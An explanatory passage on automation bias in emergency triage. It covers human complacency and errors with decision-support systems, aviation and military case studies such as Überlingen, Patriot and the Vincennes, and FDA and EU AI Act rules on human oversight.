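Checking takes time away from other work, and the better the program is, the fewer errors the checking finds. Suppose a nurse needs 30 seconds to check one of a program's ratings. If the program is wrong about one patient in ten, she finds an error every five minutes of checking on average, but if it is wrong about one in a hundred, she finds one every 50 minutes. On nearly every occasion, it is sensible for her to skip the check and attend to other patients.

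A more reliable program can be worth having even if staff check it less. Suppose a program is wrong about 10% of patients and nurses catch 80% of its errors, so 200 errors in every 10,000 patients go uncaught. The hospital then buys a program that is wrong about only 1%, but the nurses now seldom check it and catch only 20% of its errors. That leaves 80 uncaught errors, fewer than before but more than the 20 the hospital would have expected if it had assumed that nurses would still catch 80%.

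According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Simple practice doesn't overcome it.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. They had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at detecting its failures than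 people with the alternating one. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was.

The effect took only 20 minutes to appear, so a nurse could become complacent within a single shift. A hospital could also overestimate its nurses' vigilance if it tested a program on nurses who had no other work. And since some of the constant systems performed poorly throughout, people may relax once a machine's performance is steady, even if it isn't especially good.

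### Errors of omission and errors of commission

The two forms of automation bias are errors of omission, in which people miss what the machine didn't flag, and errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice. The nurse makes an error of omission if the program raises no alert about the woman with chest pain and she never looks at the woman's pulse. She makes an error of commission if the program displays "level 3" and she accepts it although she knows that the woman feels sick and has a pulse of 104. Errors of commission can kill within seconds, as they did when American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

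The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds in an experiment they published in 1999. As Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept the aircraft on target with a joystick and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

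| Events | Average correct without the aid | Average correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

(The 6.0 follows from the other averages. For the events that the aid failed to announce, any response counted as correct.)

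The aid helped its users with about 11 events and hurt their performance on about six, so a manager who looked only at the total would see a modest improvement. Students without the aid noticed almost every event that it missed, so those events were not simply hard to see.

Too much faith in the aid doesn't explain the errors either. On average, the students who used it thought that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, although the gauges and map on the same screen contradicted them. Telling staff that a program makes mistakes may therefore do little to prevent such errors.

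Competition for attention only partly explains complacency. If the aid had freed the students' attention for other tasks, they should have steered better, but they didn't, and they found the work just as difficult. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of omission (correlation 0.44) and commission (0.66). Relying on the aid may have made them feel less responsible, rather than the other way round, but the result suggests that complacency depends on who people think is responsible for monitoring, as well as on how busy they are.

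### When the machine does more of the work

Eighteen experiments, mostly with students, have compared lower and higher degrees of automation. Across these experiments, people and machines together performed better in normal operation when the machine did more of the work (a rank correlation of 0.51). But when the machine broke down and people had to take over, they performed worse if it had been doing more (−0.34). Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further.

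The trade-off was sharper in the experiments comparing a machine that only analysed information with one that also selected an action. The correlations were 0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown, though the second figure appears to rest on only two experiments. All these correlations use the order of the results rather than their size, so they indicate how consistent the effect was, not how much harm a breakdown did.

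For a triage desk, this suggests that the risk rises most when a program goes from displaying a risk estimate to displaying a triage level, such as "level 2". A nurse who chooses the level herself has to keep thinking about the patient, which helps if the program stops working. The comparison isn't exact, because a complete breakdown is easy to notice, while a program that displays a wrong level looks the same as usual.

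### Nurses and wrong predictions

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a much larger experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods. In it, 450 nursing students (mostly undergraduates) and 12 licensed nurses each monitored 10 patients remotely and rated, from 0 to 10, their concern that each patient would soon need emergency care. Participants performed well if they reported high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the rest.

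The participants could always see the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. In some cases they had no help from AI. In others they saw an AI's prediction of the percentage chance of an emergency, AI annotations that pointed out relevant data, or both.

Accurate predictions improved nurses' performance by 50% to 60%, but performance fell by more than 100% when the predictions were most wrong. Performance can fall by more than 100% if it is measured as the gap between nurses' average concern for patients heading for an emergency and their average concern for other patients. Suppose those averages are 7 and 4 when nurses work alone, a gap of 3. An improvement of 50% to 60% would widen the gap to between 4.5 and 4.8. A fall of more than 100% would make it negative, meaning that nurses would be more worried about the stable patients than the deteriorating ones.

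The annotations had very little influence, even when the data they pointed to contradicted the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". This adds to the evidence that explanations don't reliably protect people from bad advice. But the bar was much quicker to take in than the annotations, which may partly explain the result. Giving the contradictory data its own red bar would have been a fairer test of whether people can use an explanation.

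Neither the participants nor the AI did better in every case, so combining their judgements could improve decisions. But the study included only 12 licensed nurses, so it is weak evidence of how experienced staff would respond. Ten cases are also too few for anyone to develop a habit of not checking. The participants showed automation bias by following wrong predictions from a system they had barely used, but the study did not test whether they might slowly become less vigilant after months of good performance by the system.

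Experience seems to help, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
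|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested its staff only while the system was working well would not learn who could cope when it failed.

### Physicians with flawed advice from a language model

Physicians trained in AI can also follow its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received error-free suggestions. The researchers inserted clinically significant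 errors into some of the other group's suggestions, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), specifies that the course should cover ways to evaluate a model's output, so it was more than an introduction to the software. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the average for the group with flawed advice probably includes some who saw few or none of the errors. The trial compared flawed advice with correct advice, so we can't tell from it whether the physicians would have done better with no advice at all.

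A person and a machine can make the same mistake separately, so agreement with a wrong machine isn't always automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors and an AI assistant separately made the same mistake. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The assistant generated suggestions for every consultation but displayed them only in those randomly assigned to AI support.

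When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. The best estimate of the harm from seeing the suggestion is therefore the difference of 17 percentage points, rather than the full 55.8%, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

Overall, doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it. The researchers chose difficult cases and did not let the doctors use any other reference, so the benefit may be smaller in practice. One of the researchers was affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

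### How often advice has to be right

Good advice and bad advice have opposite effects, so whether a system helps overall depends on how common each is. In an invented example, people alone are right in 85% of cases. With advice, they are right in 97% of the cases where it is correct and 30% of those where it is wrong. Correct advice therefore gains 12 percentage points and wrong advice loses 55. If p is the share of cases in which the advice is correct, people do equally well with and without it when:

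97p + 30(1 − p) = 85

67p = 55

p = 0.82

The advice has to be right about 82% of the time before it helps at all.

| Advice is correct in | People with advice are right in | Change from people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of cases | 76.9% | −8.1 points |
| 82% | 84.9% | almost none |
| 90% | 90.3% | +5.3 points |
| 95% | 93.7% | +8.7 points |
| 99% | 96.3% | +11.3 points |

When a machine's advice is right more than about 91% of the time, the machine alone is more accurate than people using its advice, because people reject some correct advice and accept most of the wrong advice. Keeping a person in the decision could still be worthwhile if the errors people catch are the most dangerous ones.

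More generally, the break-even point is the loss from wrong advice divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from correct advice. It is high in this example because people who are already right 85% of the time gain little from correct advice but lose a lot from wrong advice. If they were right only 60% of the time on their own and the other figures stayed the same, advice would need to be right only about 45% of the time to break even.

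Real break-even points vary widely. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people interpreting X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, which gives a break-even point of 26%. For the students in the study, the gain was 13.0 points and the loss was 9.6, which gives 42%. In the Swedish eardrum experiment, the gain and the loss were equal, so the break-even point was 50%. We can't calculate a break-even point from Dratsch's mammogram figures unless we know how accurate the radiologists were without a suggestion.

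The invented example also assumes that people alone are equally accurate whether the machine is right or wrong. If the machine tends to fail on cases that people also find hard, its wrong advice does less harm. For example, if people alone were right in 90% of the cases the machine gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong, the gain would be 7 points and the loss 20, and the break-even point would fall to 74%.

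Complacency raises the break-even point. If staff gradually stop checking and are right in only 10% of the cases where the advice is wrong, instead of 30%, it rises from 82% to 86%. A system that was worth having when the hospital tested it could then become harmful without any change to the software. The same system can also be above the break-even point for common complaints and below it for a rare emergency.

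### Alarms that staff stop believing

People can also learn to ignore a machine. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom* describes how nurses tire of sepsis alerts that interrupt them about patients who are clearly not at risk. A nurse who dismisses these alerts by reflex is responding to the machine's record of false alarms, just as a complacent nurse responds to its record of success.

That record depends partly on how rare the condition is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. An alarm that detects 90% of them, and also goes off for 10% of the other patients, produces 18 true alerts and 98 false ones, so only about one alert in six is true. If the same alarm were used in a hospital where just five patients in 1,000 have sepsis, about one alert in 23 would be true. Staff may therefore trust an alarm at one hospital and ignore it at another.

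A less sensitive alarm can save more patients if staff take it seriously. Suppose a second alarm detects only 80% of patients with sepsis but goes off for 3% of the others. Among the 1,000 patients with 20 cases of sepsis, it produces 16 true alerts and about 29 false ones. If nurses respond to half of the first alarm's alerts and to 80% of the second's, the first alarm leads to treatment for nine patients and the second for about 13. (The response rates are invented, and a hospital would have to measure its own.)

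The two failures can occur together. A very sensitive alarm seldom misses a sick patient but often gives false warnings, so a nurse has good reason to feel reassured when it is silent and doubtful when it sounds. She might then pay too little attention to the patients it hasn't flagged and dismiss the alerts about those it has. Asking her how much she trusts the system overall would not reveal either problem.

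### Which remedies have evidence behind them

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several inexpensive remedies on 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Some participants were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and others that they had to. A third group was also taught about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

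Only the lesson about the errors reduced the number of wrong instructions that participants followed. Those who received it followed an average of 2.6 of the six, compared with 3.3 for those who had to check and 3.8 for those who could check but did not have to. Neither the word "Verify" nor a second person had any effect. None of the remedies reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.9 out of six.

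The lesson may have helped with only one kind of error because an instruction from the aid gives people an occasion to check, while an event the aid misses does not. Adding a second person did not help, which is more worrying because many hospitals and armed forces rely on a second signature. The co-pilots in the experiment also had a competing task, solving arithmetic problems while they monitored the flight. A second nurse with her own patients would be in much the same position.

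Practice helps only if it includes the program's failures. When a program is always right in training, staff learn that checking is a waste of time. People who have experienced failures in training work differently with automation afterwards, and the 1993 experiment suggests that people keep monitoring automation when its reliability varies. Hospitals should not make their programs less reliable for this purpose, but they could have nurses rate one patient in ten without the program.

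In the invented example, advice that is correct 95% of the time raises accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, so withholding it from a tenth of patients would lower overall accuracy by about 0.9 points. To make up for that, the practice would have to raise nurses' accuracy from 30% to about 49% in the remaining cases where the advice is wrong. It is uncertain whether it would do so. A hospital could avoid the loss of accuracy by using simulated patients, but it would have to take nurses away from real ones.

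Accountability might also help, because Skitka's students made more errors when they felt that monitoring was the aid's responsibility. The effect probably depends on what people are accountable for. A nurse who must answer for the patient's outcome has a reason to check the program, but if she has to justify only her departures from its advice, it is safest for her to agree. The Allegheny County hotline required a supervisor's approval to dismiss a high score, and some trauma doctors feared that overriding an AI could count against them in court. Both put more pressure on people who disagree with the machine than on those who follow it. A hospital could reduce this imbalance by reviewing a sample of accepted recommendations as well as the overrides.

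Better evidence supports showing uncertainty. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average of assessments by three LLMs from different families. The physicians who saw this information scored significantly higher.

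The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light was in effect a second machine's opinion on the first, so the physicians may have relied on it as others rely on the original advice. If so, a green light on a wrong recommendation could make matters worse, and this could happen because LLMs from different companies share errors. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so the physicians also had far more reason to pay attention to the light than a nurse whose program is wrong once in a hundred patients. That nurse would nearly always see a green light and could soon stop checking it.

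### Testing people and machine together

The Ohio State researchers argue that a hospital should test a system together with the people who will use it, on cases where its output is good, mediocre and poor. They call this joint activity testing and have been developing it since 2020. Most of their earlier studies had 20 to 30 participants, so a single hospital could run a study of that size.

Such a test can reverse the choice between two products. In an invented example, program A is right for 95% of patients and program B for 92%. With either program, nurses are right in 97% of the cases where the program is right. Program A displays only a large red verdict, and nurses using it are right in just 20% of the cases where it is wrong. Program B shows which information it is missing, and nurses using it are right in 60% of the cases where it is wrong. Overall, nurses are right in 93.2% of cases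 with program A and 94.0% with program B, even though program B is less accurate on its own.

One of the researchers' preliminary design principles is that a machine should show people where its information doesn't match reality, even when it can't detect the mismatch itself. Program B does something close to this. If it displays "no electrocardiogram yet", a nurse holding the electrocardiogram can see that the program is working from incomplete information.

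The hardest part of designing the test is choosing how often the program should be wrong. If it is wrong about one patient in 100, observing 100 errors takes 10,000 cases. Twenty nurses would each have to rate 500 patients, which takes 20 hours at 2.4 minutes a patient. Making one recommendation in ten wrong would cut this to two hours, but the nurses would soon become suspicious and check more than they would at work. Most experiments on automation bias had error rates at least that high, so they may underestimate how badly people respond to rare errors.

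As a practical compromise, the hospital could show each nurse a long run of correct recommendations before the first wrong one, and analyse responses to that first error separately. Each nurse can be taken by surprise only once, so 40 nurses would provide 40 such observations. The nurses should have their usual interruptions, since people in the 1993 experiment monitored well when they had nothing else to do. They should also judge comparable cases without the program, so that the hospital can calculate a break-even point and distinguish automation bias from mistakes the nurses would have made anyway.

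The test should record what nurses look at as well as what they decide. A nurse who accepts a correct recommendation without opening the vital signs has made no error, but would probably have accepted a wrong one too. If nurses open the vital signs before accepting 80% of recommendations in the first month and only 30% in the sixth, the hospital has a warning before any patient comes to harm. The record will be incomplete, because nurses can also check a recommendation by looking at the patient, which software doesn't log.

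## Deciding who has the last word

A hospital that has tested its nurses and its program together still has to decide whose answer to follow when they disagree. A nurse with ten minutes can order another test or ask a doctor, but there's no time for that when the decision has to be made in ten seconds, so the hospital has to make the rule in advance. Airlines and armies face the same problem, and official investigations of their accidents show what can happen when the rule is unclear or doesn't suit the situation.

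### Four ways to divide authority

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Time the person needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides with advice | Nothing happens | Enough to read the advice, check it and act, in every case | The person acts too late, or approves the advice without checking it |
| The machine acts unless vetoed | The machine's choice goes ahead | Enough to notice a mistake and stop it before it becomes irreversible | The chance to stop it passes before the person has finished checking |
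| The machine acts alone within limits | The machine's choice goes ahead | None during the case, but a good deal beforehand to set the limits | A case that nobody foresaw falls inside the limits |
| The machine hands over uncertain cases | The uncertain cases wait | None for most cases, but enough to understand the others from the beginning | The machine is confident and wrong, or hands over too many cases at once |

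If a nurse who decides with advice has no time to check it, the program in effect makes the decision.

A person can veto a program's decision only if they can check it before the action becomes irreversible. Suppose a triage program sends level 3 patients to the waiting room after 20 seconds, and a nurse needs 30 seconds to check a rating. She will be too late to stop the program, but she can call a patient back. A missile crew that needs 30 seconds to check and has only 20 has no veto, because it can't reverse a launch.

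If the machine acts alone, it matters which mistakes its limits allow. A hospital could let its program raise a patient's urgency from level 3 to level 2 but never lower it. The program could then cause overtriage but could not undo a nurse's correct decision to treat someone urgently.

Having a program hand only its uncertain cases to a person leaves that person the most time for the cases that need it. In an invented example, a program is confident about 900 of 1,000 patients and wrong about nine of those 900. It would be wrong about 40 of the other 100, while a nurse would be wrong about 25. Handing those 100 to the nurse reduces total errors from 49 to 34. At 2.4 minutes a patient, the nurse spends four hours on triage instead of the 40 hours it would take to see all 1,000. But nobody reviews the nine cases in which the program is confident and wrong.

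Uncertain cases can also arrive together. If a chemical leak sends in 40 patients unlike any in the program's records, the program may refer all of them to staff, and one nurse would need 96 minutes to triage them.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructed what both crews did, second by second, in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

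Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which works independently of ground controllers. It queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft, tracks their distance and height, and recalculates every second the time left until each one's closest approach. At the height these two were flying, it calls out "traffic" about 48 seconds before that point and gives an instruction to climb or descend at about 35 seconds. The two aircraft's systems coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

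The instructions assume that pilots will respond within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. The table shows why both crews need to comply. It assumes that the aircraft start at the same height and leaves out the time they take to reach that rate.

| What the crews do | Vertical gap after 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Both follow their instructions | 1,500 feet |
| One follows, the other stays level | 750 feet |
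| One follows, the other does the opposite | None |

A crew that does the opposite of its instruction therefore cancels the other crew's escape, which is worse than doing nothing. Reliable compliance is also harder to get from two crews than from one. If each independently obeys nine times in ten, both obey in only 81% of encounters.

At Überlingen, one crew did the opposite:

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
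|---|---|
| 50 | Both systems called out "traffic" |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich began telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS told the Boeing crew to descend and the Tupolev crew to climb, just as the Tupolev pilot began to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeated the order to descend |
| 22 | TCAS told the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew told the controller that they were descending because of TCAS |
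| 8 | TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb faster |

Three seconds after the TCAS instruction to climb, the Tupolev's copilot pointed out that it conflicted with the controller's instruction, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot had no official role on that flight. The controller did not know that TCAS had given any instructions, because the equipment that would have sent them to the ground automatically was not in use. The Boeing crew could not report theirs for 23 seconds because the radio channel was busy.

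The crews also had contradictory rules. Under one part of the Tupolev's operations manual, the pilots' own lookout and the controller's instructions were the most important protection against collision, and TCAS was an addition. Another part prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS instruction. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS instruction but left pilots full authority to use their best judgement. The BFU lists these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident.

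ICAO afterwards changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

Giving TCAS the last word makes sense for reasons that don't apply to most decision support systems. TCAS coordinates both aircraft at once, while the controller needed almost eight seconds to give one order to one crew. TCAS also had accurate heights for both aircraft and a narrow task with a clear right answer. A triage program doesn't have to coordinate its rating of one patient with another hospital's rating of someone else, so the accident is weak evidence that nurses should obey the program.

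One collision also can't show how often following TCAS prevents or causes an accident. That would require a record of encounters in which the aircraft missed each other. TCAS has limits too. It can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder. The version on both aircraft could reverse its instructions, but it kept telling the Tupolev crew to climb until the collision.

Better rules for pilots would also have left other problems unsolved. Zurich's management had tolerated one controller working alone at quiet times of night while a colleague rested. Controllers in Karlsruhe received an automatic warning of the conflict more than two minutes before the collision and tried 11 times to telephone Zurich. They could in theory have warned the crews in time on the emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate with Zurich first.

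### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 Iraq war, American crews of the Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft. One was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) flying straight at the crew. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

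Formally, the crew made the decision, with advice from the machine. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes the operating protocol as "largely automatic". FlightGlobal reports that the same installation had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. That success is unlikely to have made its operators more inclined to question the system.

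The crew also had little information to challenge the classification with, and another minute might not have given them any more. The system's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment should have answered a radio signal to show that the aircraft was friendly, but it had a fault that the pilots probably couldn't see. The Patriot crew had not loaded the codes for a second identification method, and much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

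Waiting might still have helped, because the Ministry of Defence concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits while a real missile approaches may die. Suppose a delay would correct 90% of false classifications but give each real missile an extra 20% chance of hitting its target. The table shows how the delay would affect ten alerts in two invented wars.

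| | Aircraft saved by waiting | Extra missile hits |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy missile attack: nine real threats, one friendly aircraft | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Few missiles: two real threats, eight friendly aircraft | 7.2 | 0.4 |

The same rule for crews can therefore be sensible in one war and disastrous in another. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not Iraq, where Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had wrongly classified just one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a threat, that would have produced about four false alerts alongside the nine real ones. Almost a third of its alerts would then have been wrong. (The one in 10,000 is invented.)

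The board called for more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. The shootdowns support that recommendation, but they can't show that operators with more control would have made fewer mistakes overall. Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counts eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. People also mistake friendly forces for enemies. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

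The British inquiry found eight factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado, including the flight route and the rules of engagement. It concluded that a reply from the aircraft's encrypted identification system would have prevented the shootdown, so repairing that system could have saved the crew without changing who had the last word. The repair would not have corrected the overbroad criteria, which could have caused a similar mistake later.

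### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner climbing out of the Iranian airport of Bandar Abbas, and killed all 290 people on board. The captain had the last word, and his ship's combat system, Aegis, was tracking the aircraft accurately. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the system's recordings with what the crew remembered:

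| | System recordings around the time of firing | What several of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 12,000 to 13,000 feet | About 7,800 feet |
| Direction | Climbing | Descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Identification signal | A code that civilian aircraft use | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had selected the airliner on his screen, but the equipment that requested identification codes kept searching near the airport for almost 90 seconds because he had to move its search area by hand. It could have picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground there. After the operator announced a possible F-14, much of the crew treated the identification as settled.

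One petty officer then began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his display would have shown it climbing. Medical officers who advised the investigation suggested that stress had led him to fit the data to what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The officer advising the captain on air defence passed the reports on without looking at his own display. The large screens the captain was watching could not show height in real time.

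The captain was also fighting Iranian gunboats and dealing with a jammed gun. Fogarty estimated that the captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. The US Department of Defense published the findings with comments from the head of US Central Command, who thought the captain had to make the real decision in less than a minute.

A person with the last word can therefore protect against a machine's mistake only if they see what the machine has recorded. On the Vincennes, correct data passed through several people, and the captain heard a wrong version. One officer stood up and said the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain raised his hand in acknowledgement, but the warning did not change the outcome.

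On a nearby frigate, USS Sides, another captain judged the same aircraft not to be a threat. He considered its height, which he noted as 11,000 feet, its likely distance from his own ship, and the absence of signals from a fighter's radar. The aircraft was heading for the Vincennes, so the two captains were not judging quite the same case, and their disagreement should not be treated as a small noise audit.

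Fogarty thought that the captain of the Vincennes might not have fired if he had relied only on data from the ship's Aegis system. This doesn't mean the system should have made the decision. Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, and crews had standing instructions to label every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown, assumed enemy". A program allowed to fire on any assumed enemy that kept approaching and ignored warnings might also have shot down the airliner.

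Even the effect of the wrong height is uncertain. The head of Central Command thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it was decisive, given the other signs of danger and the lack of time. Recordings can show what the crew could have seen, but not what the captain would have done if they had told him the right height. The investigators were also American officers examining an American ship, and they did not have the airliner's flight recorders.

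### Urgent software under the FDA's guidance

In its guidance of 29 January 2026, which replaced a version from three weeks earlier, the FDA sets out four legal conditions that clinical software must meet to fall outside the definition of a medical device:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
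3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the professional does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that acts alone, or acts unless someone vetoes it, would probably fail the third condition even if there were plenty of time. A program that only advises a triage nurse could meet the first three. The FDA doesn't generally count single measurements of pulse or blood pressure as a signal pattern, so the program could use figures the nurse types in. But it would fail the fourth condition, because the agency assumes that urgent decisions leave too little time for the review that condition requires.

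The agency gives the example of software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain, based on the patient's history and documented findings. It does not intend to enforce device requirements on this software, but software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury remains a regulated device because the patient may need immediate treatment.

One objection concerns the FDA's view that urgency makes automation bias worse. The agency's evidence is a 2004 paper by Mary Cummings on time-critical decision support, which is much older than the software the guidance now covers. Later experiments only partly support the claim. In one, a countdown made pathologists rely slightly more on an AI but did not make harmful reversals more common.

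The objection weakens only one of the two reasons for the policy. Even if urgency had no effect on automation bias, a nurse with 20 seconds could not complete a 60-second review. A developer could better answer the agency by showing that clinicians can check a particular program in the time they actually have, perhaps because it displays one reason that they can confirm at a glance. The guidance is not legally binding and allows developers to propose other ways of enabling independent review. But its statement about time-critical software is broad, so a developer should not count on an exemption.

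When software for urgent decisions is regulated as a medical device, its developer has to meet the requirements for such devices, which can include FDA clearance or approval before sale. Regulation doesn't prohibit the software or settle who has the last word. The hospital still has to decide that and make sure its staff have time to carry out their part.

### Triage and dispatch under the EU AI Act

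The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers emergency decisions more directly. Its list of high-risk uses of AI includes evaluating and classifying emergency calls, dispatching police, firefighters or medical aid or setting priorities among them, and triaging emergency patients. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover an AI successor to Patriot or Aegis.

High-risk systems are legal, but their providers have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

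- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is working badly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output in a particular case
- stop the system safely.

A hospital or ambulance service that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act does not require a person to approve every triage rating or dispatch decision. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, however, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For triage, a hospital could argue that any of the four arrangements satisfies the oversight duty. The argument would be weakest for a machine that acts alone, because a person who looks only at monthly reports can't override a decision in time to protect the patient.

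Under the Act as adopted, these duties apply to the uses on this list from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards were not ready. Hospitals and ambulance services should check the amended text before relying on either date.

The power to override a system is little use to someone who has no time to exercise it. A hospital could test this by inserting wrong ratings into a realistic simulation and counting how many its nurses notice and how many they correct before the patient would have been harmed. If they notice 16 of 20 but correct only six in time, more training in spotting errors would address at most the four they missed. For the ten they noticed but didn't correct in time, the hospital would have to delay the program's action, make it easier to reverse, or take away the program's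 authority to act.

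## Checking the results in real emergency services

A simulation can show whether nurses are able to correct a program's mistakes in time, but not whether they will still do so in a crowded department a year later or whether patients will be better off. To find out, a hospital has to compare results with and without the program after it enters service, and the answer depends heavily on how the hospital makes the comparison.

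### A triage tool in three American departments

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) examined 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States. It compared the six months before each department introduced a triage tool with the six months after.

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the finances of the same departments, describes how the tool works. The tool uses information that nurses already collect when patients arrive to estimate each patient's risk of critical care (defined as intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery is above a threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the chance of admission to choose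 between levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommendation and a short explanation within seconds, then decides which level to assign.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients at level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Critical-care patients at level 1 or 2 | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

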